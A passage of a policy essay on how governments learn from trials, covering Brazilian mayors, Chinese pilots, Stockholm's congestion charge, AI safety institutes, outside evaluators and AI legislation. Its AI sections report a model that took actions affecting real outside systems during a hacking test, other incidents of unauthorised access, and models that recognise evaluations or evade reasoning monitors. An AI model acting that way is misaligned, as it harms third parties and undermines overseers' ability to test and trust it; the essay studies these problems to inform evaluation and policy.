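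In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Many then saw the result of a real trial and estimated again. On average their estimates moved towards the result, though about a quarter of the officials never changed theirs. They did not favour findings that confirmed what they already thought.

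The officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was too small. A trial in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. On simple assumptions, someone following Bayes' rule would give the Colombian result about 11 times the weight, relative to their earlier opinion. The officials gave it 1.8 times the weight. A minister who reads evidence this way will give too much weight to a small pilot or too little to a large one.

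Inertia may matter in Brazil too. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, they estimated that the research had persuaded a larger share of the cities that already sent taxpayers some communication than of those that sent none, although they conceded that another model could explain the pattern.

### Pilots that officials want to succeed

China's central government has tried out policies in selected places for decades. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied these experiments from 1980 onwards. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title, they used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 experiments by 98 central ministries and commissions.

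The ministries usually picked places likely to make a policy look good. An earlier version of *Policy Experimentation in China* reports that more than 80 per cent of the experiments favoured more economically developed localities. Local politicians then put more effort into the pilots than anyone could once the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for these distortions when it interpreted the results.

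The fee waiver might cut emergency admissions by 10 per cent in two rich provinces. Three percentage points of that cut would come from the provinces' spare doctors, and two from a governor who telephones clinics every week to impress the capital. Without either advantage, a national scheme would achieve 5 per cent. If the ministry allows for the doctors but does not know about the calls, it will expect 7 per cent, and may then blame the other provinces for carrying out the scheme badly.

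A public lottery for pilot sites, which Campbell recommended, would remove the rich provinces' advantage. It would not stop governors from intervening, because a governor whose province was chosen by lottery would have the same reason to impress the capital. Wang and Yang's findings count against a purely technocratic reading of policy trials, since the ministries had plenty of experts and pilots but got their data from officials with careers to protect.

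### The Stockholm congestion charge

Stockholm's charge on driving into and out of the inner city began as a condition of a deal between political parties. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson 2014) recounts that economists had recommended such charges for decades without interesting voters. Environmentalists took up the idea in the 1990s. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised that there would be no road tolls in the next term. Her party won but needed the Greens to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial lasting several years. The Social Democrats agreed, and their broken promise became the favourite argument of the charge's opponents.

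The city council voted for the trial in 2003. According to Intelligent Transport's *The Stockholm experience*, the city turned out to have no legal power to levy the charge, so the national government introduced it as a state tax. Legal complaints about the choice of technology helped shorten the trial to seven months. Politicians also exempted a crowded bypass from the charge because surrounding municipalities objected.

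Opponents proposed a referendum, confident that they would win it. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, because it would let people reject the charge and still vote for the party. The politicians scheduled the referendum for September 2006, after the trial and on the same day as the general election.

From January to July 2006, drivers paid 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed a ring around Stockholm's inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22 per cent, compared with an official target of 10 to 15 per cent, and queuing times fell by 30 to 50 per cent. When the charge ended on 31 July, traffic rebounded at once, though it stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level. It fell back to its trial level when the government reintroduced the charge in August 2007. The trial was not randomised, but any other explanation would have to account for why traffic fell when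 the charge began, rebounded when it ended and fell again when it returned. The city had also added bus services, but Eliasson attributes almost none of the reduction to them.

In early 2004, 43 per cent of the city's residents said they would vote for a permanent charge. Support fell to 34 per cent just before the trial and rose to 53 per cent once it was under way. In the referendum, 53 per cent of valid votes in the city favoured keeping the charge.

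About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, which had no legal force. Eliasson et al. (2008) note that a majority of all the votes, including the city's, were against the charge. That total does not represent regional opinion well, because the municipalities that voted had liberal or conservative majorities and polls there had shown opposition. But suburban commuters also paid the charge, and the official result depended on a decision to count only the city's votes.

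On the day of the referendum on Stockholm's congestion charge, voters also gave both the city and the country centre-right majorities. The parties in Stockholm had promised to respect the referendum, so the new city government asked for the charge its parties had opposed. Voters had kept a reform while dismissing the government that introduced it. Popper relied on elections to correct mistakes. A separate vote on one measure makes up for much of what a general election lacks, because it lets voters judge the measure separately from the government.

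The charge still needed a deal over its revenue. Because it was a state tax, the money went to the national treasury, and Stockholm's politicians feared that the government would cut the city's transport grants by the same amount. National and regional politicians agreed on a ten-year transport package worth about 10 billion euros, in which the revenue would help pay for a new bypass. Börjesson, in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, calls this agreement the turning point for political support. The trial had shown that the charge reduced queues, but the parties backed it once it also brought in money from the national government.

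This bargain made later corrections harder. Börjesson points out that politicians cannot easily revise a package with many parties when new facts emerge, since each party agreed to the whole. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013 as part of a similar package. The largest project in that package was a rail link whose expected benefits were worth less than half its cost. In an advisory referendum in 2014, 55 per cent of voters there wanted to abolish the charge, but the politicians kept it because the package depended on the revenue.

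Stockholm could still correct details of its scheme. The scheme originally exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels, and their share rose from 3 per cent in 2006 to 15 per cent in 2009. But many of these cars could also run on petrol, and critics questioned the environmental benefits of ethanol. The government closed the exemption to newly sold cars in 2009 and ended it for all cars in 2012.

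Public support for the Stockholm congestion charge reached 72 per cent in 2013, then fell to about 60 per cent in 2016, after the government raised the peak charge by 75 per cent and extended the scheme to a bypass that had been free. Börjesson and Fukushima (2025) used records covering all Swedish citizens and their cars to study who pays, and found the charge weakly regressive, meaning that it takes a slightly larger share of income from people who earn less. The charge remains in force in 2026, and its critics and defenders can now argue about this finding too.

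### Can voters and officials read the results?

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman thought Popper assumed too readily that the state and its citizens can recognise social problems and tell whether a remedy has worked. Friedman objected that people see political facts through theories they already hold. To know what a policy did, they also must work out what would have happened without it, which they cannot observe. He cited research on public opinion and political psychology as evidence that most people are too uninformed and dogmatic to do this well.

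Some of the Stockholm evidence supports him. Private car trips across the ring fell by about 30 per cent, but drivers' own accounts of their behaviour implied a fall in traffic of only 5 to 10 per cent, so they had not noticed roughly three quarters of the change they had made. People also forgot their earlier opinions. In 2006, 29 per cent of voters said both that they would vote yes and that they had become more positive that year, but a year later only 13 per cent of voters remembered becoming more positive. Support also rose among people who had no car or rarely crossed the ring. Börjesson attributes the change in opinion to a preference for whatever arrangement already exists, so voters were not simply judging the traffic figures.

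Yet people can notice an empty road without understanding their own travel habits. After the first day, two newspapers reported in their headlines that every fourth car had disappeared. Eliasson reports that perceived effects were the most important factor in explaining people's attitudes, though he adds that attitudes also influence what people perceive. When the charge stopped, traffic rebounded before the vote. Stockholmers could therefore observe much of what Friedman said they would have to imagine.

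A government also doesn't have to rely on what one person can work out. Before the trial, a computer model predicted that traffic would fall by 16 per cent over the charged hours. Several experts thought this unrealistically large, but traffic actually fell by about 20 per cent. The Brazilian officials were also less dogmatic than one would expect from Friedman's argument, although they gave too little weight to sample size.

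His objection has more force when a policy's effects are slow or hidden. If the fee waiver lapsed, nobody would see kidney damage return the following week, the way Stockholm's drivers saw traffic return. Voters judging the waiver would have to rely on statisticians for the figures, and on the patients' association and the finance ministry to explain them.

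## AI safety institutes and independent evaluators as expert testers

Nobody can tell from ordinary use of an AI model whether it could break into a hospital's computers, whereas Stockholm's voters could judge the congestion charge partly by looking at the roads. A government that wants to know what a model can do therefore needs specialists to test it. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to do this, and AI companies have begun to give private evaluators access to their models as well. These testers are the closest thing in AI governance to the experts in Popper's procedure, although they test products rather than reforms.

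### The public institutes and their changing orders

Rishi Sunak's government created Britain's institute as a taskforce in 2023 and made it the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers went on testing models for dangerous abilities much as before, so the minister changed which evils they looked for more than how they tested for them.

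The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. Developers give it access by agreement, because no British law requires them to. The October 2026 budget gave the institute an extra £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Because the institute relies on companies' goodwill, it has a reason not to sound like their regulator.

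The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and told it to examine national security risks, assess foreign models and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

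An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found the centre in poor shape in November. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A new director lasted only a few days in April, his replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing findings on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff now report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear the White House could have findings altered or muted to suit the industry, while others hope the closer connection will bring the centre more money and attention.

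Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August. A month later the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). NIST has announced a separate platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) describes in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Exclusive data are useful because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

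The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 and has reported a staff of more than 125, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. The office outsources some of its technical work, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangerous capabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

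Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed an international network of these bodies in 2024. The network cannot require anything of developers, but its members run joint tests, partly to find out whether teams working in different languages get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 they too dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

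### A hacking test that reached real computers

In 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, for the risk that it might help people attack computer networks. In the test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers ran the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to try. They also gave it internet access, which was their normal practice at the time.

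The institute ran the evaluation 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute set out to measure the model's skill, but it also learned something about the model's conduct. Popper's engineer looks for unwanted effects like these, though here the test itself caused them.

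Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would be about 11 to 35 per cent. This range accounts only for chance variation between runs. A different exercise, or the same exercise with the safeguards on, might have produced a much higher or lower rate, so 21 per cent is a poor guide to what ordinary users will experience.

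Anthropic's own records show how much the set-up can matter. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. The two results are not directly comparable. In the company's cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

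The institute published its report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. On 31 August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the institute's incident and Anthropic's own earlier incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic listed changes it had made in response. In October it published its analysis of the nine runs alongside an independent report from the institute, which could not have ordered Anthropic to do any of this.

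Outside scrutiny also exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. While gathering transcripts for METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic's staff found a set that the July search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is only partly reassuring, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

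### Why METR agreed with Anthropic and doubted its evidence

Anthropic also publishes its own assessments of catastrophic risk. One section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It reasons that the models probably cannot do much serious harm unnoticed, that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive fault that nobody has discovered, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch most lesser faults before they led to disaster.

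In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July 2026 was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

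A reader can reasonably accept a conclusion and still think the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a reader is already 90 per cent sure that a model is safe (odds of 9 to 1), and that a safe model would pass the company's checks 95 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 95/80, or about 1.2, and raises the reader's confidence only to 91 per cent. If an unsafe model would pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to almost 99 per cent. METR doubted that Anthropic's checks could distinguish safe from unsafe models this well, so its agreement depended heavily on its view of the models' abilities.

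This reassurance will not last, because the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need to show that its safeguards work or that its models have the aims it intended, which are the parts of the case METR found weakest.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their text but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

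METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. In November, with much better access, METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR and Anthropic therefore disagree partly about when the company should have become more cautious.

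### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, set out new terms that gave a METR team better access, similar to an employee's. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI made with four organisations in November. The table compares both arrangements with the earlier terms of METR's October review.

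| | METR's October review | Anthropic's new terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Three METR authors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | The internal version of one risk report | Internal tools and non-public data, with company equipment and a workspace | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each |
| Who decides on publication | Anthropic could veto it | METR; Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators, though OpenAI can request delays |
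| What the company can redact | Any part of the review | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information |

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) put the loss of Anthropic's veto in the headline, and this is a real gain for METR. But a company that cannot block a report may still be able to remove evidence from it.

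METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) opens with the summary that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed information that could help other developers move faster.

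The reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing a shortcut in AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. METR was also free to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Popper's rival critics can't see this evidence, though it is the sort on which they would be most useful.

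Redaction is not always so extensive. Earlier in the year METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

Some critics think that METR is too close to the companies for the terms to matter much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

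METR's published criticisms count against the suggestion that friendship has kept it quiet, though nobody can know what a more distant evaluator would have written. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic does require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it.

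Access is also of limited use without sound methods. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Models that recognise a test

Campbell worried about officials who change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, and evaluators now have a similar problem with models. During a test, a model sometimes writes in its reasoning that the situation looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. If the model then behaves better than it would elsewhere, the test result is too favourable.

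According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, Apollo Research examined an early version and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned so frequently that it might be in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, because it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without much more work. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk.

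The problem persists. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

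A small error in estimating this awareness can have a large effect. Assume that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate *r* when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − *a*)*r*

An evaluator who observes a rate of 2 per cent, and sees remarks about testing in half the transcripts, might take *a* to be 50 per cent and conclude that *r* is 4 per cent. But a model can recognise a test without writing it down, so the evaluator cannot determine *a* from the written remarks alone. If the model recognised 80 per cent of the tests, *r* is 10 per cent.

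The opposite bias is also possible, because a model may take risks when it has been led to believe it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts described a simulation, but Claude was working on real systems. It might have been more careful if it had been certain it was dealing with a real company.

Evaluators can respond by making tests more like ordinary use or by intervening inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Such an experiment gives better evidence than the model's own remarks, but only if the researchers suppress the right activity and disturb nothing else.

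### How close the testers come to an experiment

An experiment in Popper's sense needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Capability tests meet this requirement well. If a developer claims that a model cannot break into a certain kind of network, one successful run refutes the claim. Safeguard tests work similarly. Specialists try to get around a model's protections and record how much time and skill it takes. A success shows that the protections can fail, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence because someone more skilled may succeed later. Claims that a model has no hidden misalignment meet the requirement least well, as METR's review suggests, because a clean result may mean only that the test could not have found the fault. No feasible number of runs can rule out very rare harms either.

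Experiments also need judges who are independent of the people whose claims they test. Taxpayers fund the British institute, but it depends on developers for access, and the government's other ties to them are growing. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new national biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

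The American centre's independence from its own government is more doubtful. The centre reports informally to the White House, and Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that its parent department has removed a ban on political interference from the department's scientific integrity policy. That change followed a dispute over census research and had no stated connection with AI.

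Popper relied on publication to let other people find mistakes. The British institute met this requirement well when it reported an embarrassing failure in its own testing. The American centre now fails it almost completely. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that AI's high-stakes outputs should not be accepted entirely on institutional faith, without verifiable evidence. Some results must stay secret, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, but an institute can publish how it tested a model and how confident it is without revealing one.

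Of these bodies, only the European Commission can force a developer to change course. The AP story contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and prescribe national standards. Members of Congress have proposed regulators with comparable powers over AI, but none of their bills has become law.

Popper gave the final decision to a government that voters can dismiss, so he would not necessarily have wanted the testers to hold this power themselves. An institute without powers could still fit his scheme if ministers had to act on its findings or explain publicly why they would not. The British institute at least has ministers' attention. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the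 AI Security Institute* (2026). In November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Neither the appointment nor the letter obliges ministers to respond to a bad test result.

### Testing a model and testing a rule

Even a perfect test of a model does not show whether a policy works. The British institute's 43 runs were evidence about Mythos 5, but to learn whether testing before release makes people safer, researchers would have to estimate what would happen without it. Companies might have found the same faults themselves, or passing a test might have made them careless. Campbell asked this kind of question about the Connecticut crackdown, and almost nobody has answered it for frontier AI.

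A few studies have measured the effects of other AI rules. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using hourly records from more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also increased their use of tools that get around internet blocks. Because the ban began suddenly and the study had a foreign comparison group, this is fairly good evidence that the ban briefly reduced output, but the study did not measure whether it protected anyone's privacy.

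Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Because the law gives employers much discretion over whether their tools are covered, the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking it. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These checks exposed weak drafting and enforcement, but they did not establish whether the audits reduced discrimination in hiring.

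Rules for frontier models are harder to study than either of these. Only a few companies make such models, and they sell much the same product everywhere, so a country without a rule may still benefit from one adopted elsewhere, which makes that country a poor comparison. The harms that worry governments most are also rare, or have not happened yet.

Researchers could still test parts of a policy against outcomes that occur more often. A regulator might randomly choose which models get a deep outside inspection, then count the incidents that inspectors find but the company's own search missed. Anthropic's fourth incident would have counted, since it was found because METR needed the transcripts, but one case cannot show how often outside inspection would find something new.

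## How firms, states and publics bargain over AI rules

METR could request the transcripts that exposed Anthropic's fourth incident only because Anthropic had agreed to a review. In 2025 and 2026, Congress, the American states, the White House and the companies fought over whether a law should give outside inspectors that access at every frontier company, and over related questions. Each took the others into account when it acted, so their fight is a good case for examining partisan mutual adjustment.

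### The states and the attempts to override them

American states acted on AI before Congress did. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lindblom's ideas to study how AI policy forms, reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Companies that sell one product across the country did not want to follow fifty sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without offering federal rules in exchange. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban, as did many Republican governors. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

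In September 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York adopted a similar law in December. These laws were prior decisions in Lindblom's sense, because a federal law overriding them would have to take away protections that people already have.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for Congress that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted it. But states have sometimes retreated too, as Colorado did in May 2026 when it replaced its broad AI Act before the original had taken effect.

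### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

Trump began his second term by telling officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts that his July 2025 plan treated AI as a race with China that America would win by leaving companies alone. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models, telling reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead. According to Fortune (2026), he signed a version of the order in June without a ceremony.

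In July, employees of frontier AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to control the results, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. The statement did not specify when to use those tools, so people who disagreed about the timing could still sign it.

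Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wanted them to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace together. He also asked the United States to keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk agreed about an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening.

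David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by big firms to turn regulation to their advantage. Congress was not ready to act in any case. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three Senate proposals, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, had no date for a vote either.

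On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is not a law, but Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Both could support the text because they expected different things to follow from it, like Lindblom's two legislators who vote for the same tax cut.

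In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. He also wanted a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before companies could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

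On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's promises (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of December each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

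Trump's own statements moved back and forth during these months. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced the task force that negotiated the December dates. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. These statements are hard to follow as a policy but make more sense as a series of replies to worried voters, competing advisers and foreign governments. Lindblom would not have expected them to share a single rationale.

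### What the three bills would do

By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in these respects:

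| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
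| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | The government could require them |
| Republican backers | None formally | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would start 18 months after it became law.

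Bargaining changed the FRONTIER bill, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill combined audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, which would have spared companies from differing state rules. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and neither do the other two bills. States can accept her version more easily, but she has lost the Republican sponsor who would help it pass. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking.

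Anthropic changed its position on the same question. In October it circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws and defined a catastrophe as an incident causing 50 or more deaths. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the draft provoked a backlash and that a senior Anthropic policy official retracted parts of it. By 30 November Amodei was writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Outside criticism probably led to the change, as Lindblom would have expected.

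### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks repeated his charge after the November essay, with a better argument than he had given in September. He wrote that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb, "especially when their product is a single model family", but which businesses that adapt many small models for particular customers cannot.

Suppose an assessment costs $5 million per model. A company that earns $20 billion from one model would spend 0.025 per cent of that revenue. A firm that has adapted fifty small models would have to spend $250 million, probably far more than it earns. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a law that covers every model but weak against one that covers only the frontier. Obernolte's cosponsor Scott Franklin said the original FRONTIER Act was aimed at only the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.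 But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers could avoid Sacks's objection by exempting small models, but that would leave the advocates' problem unsolved.

Some on the left share the worry about capture but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to claim AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. On this view, the remedy for capture is a regulator that can say no to the companies.

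The text of a proposal is better evidence of regulatory capture than its author's motives. A company seeking protection from rivals and lawsuits would want a federal law that overrides state laws and shields companies that comply from liability. Anthropic's October draft went some way towards overriding state laws. In his November essay, Amodei mostly rejects such an override and wholly rejects the shield, writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

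### A postponement in Brussels and a request from the NSA

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, so bargaining there was over when its rules would apply. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were also behind schedule. The European Commission responded that November with a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus.

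The amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported, days before the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply. They postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. They also banned apps that use AI to make nude images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

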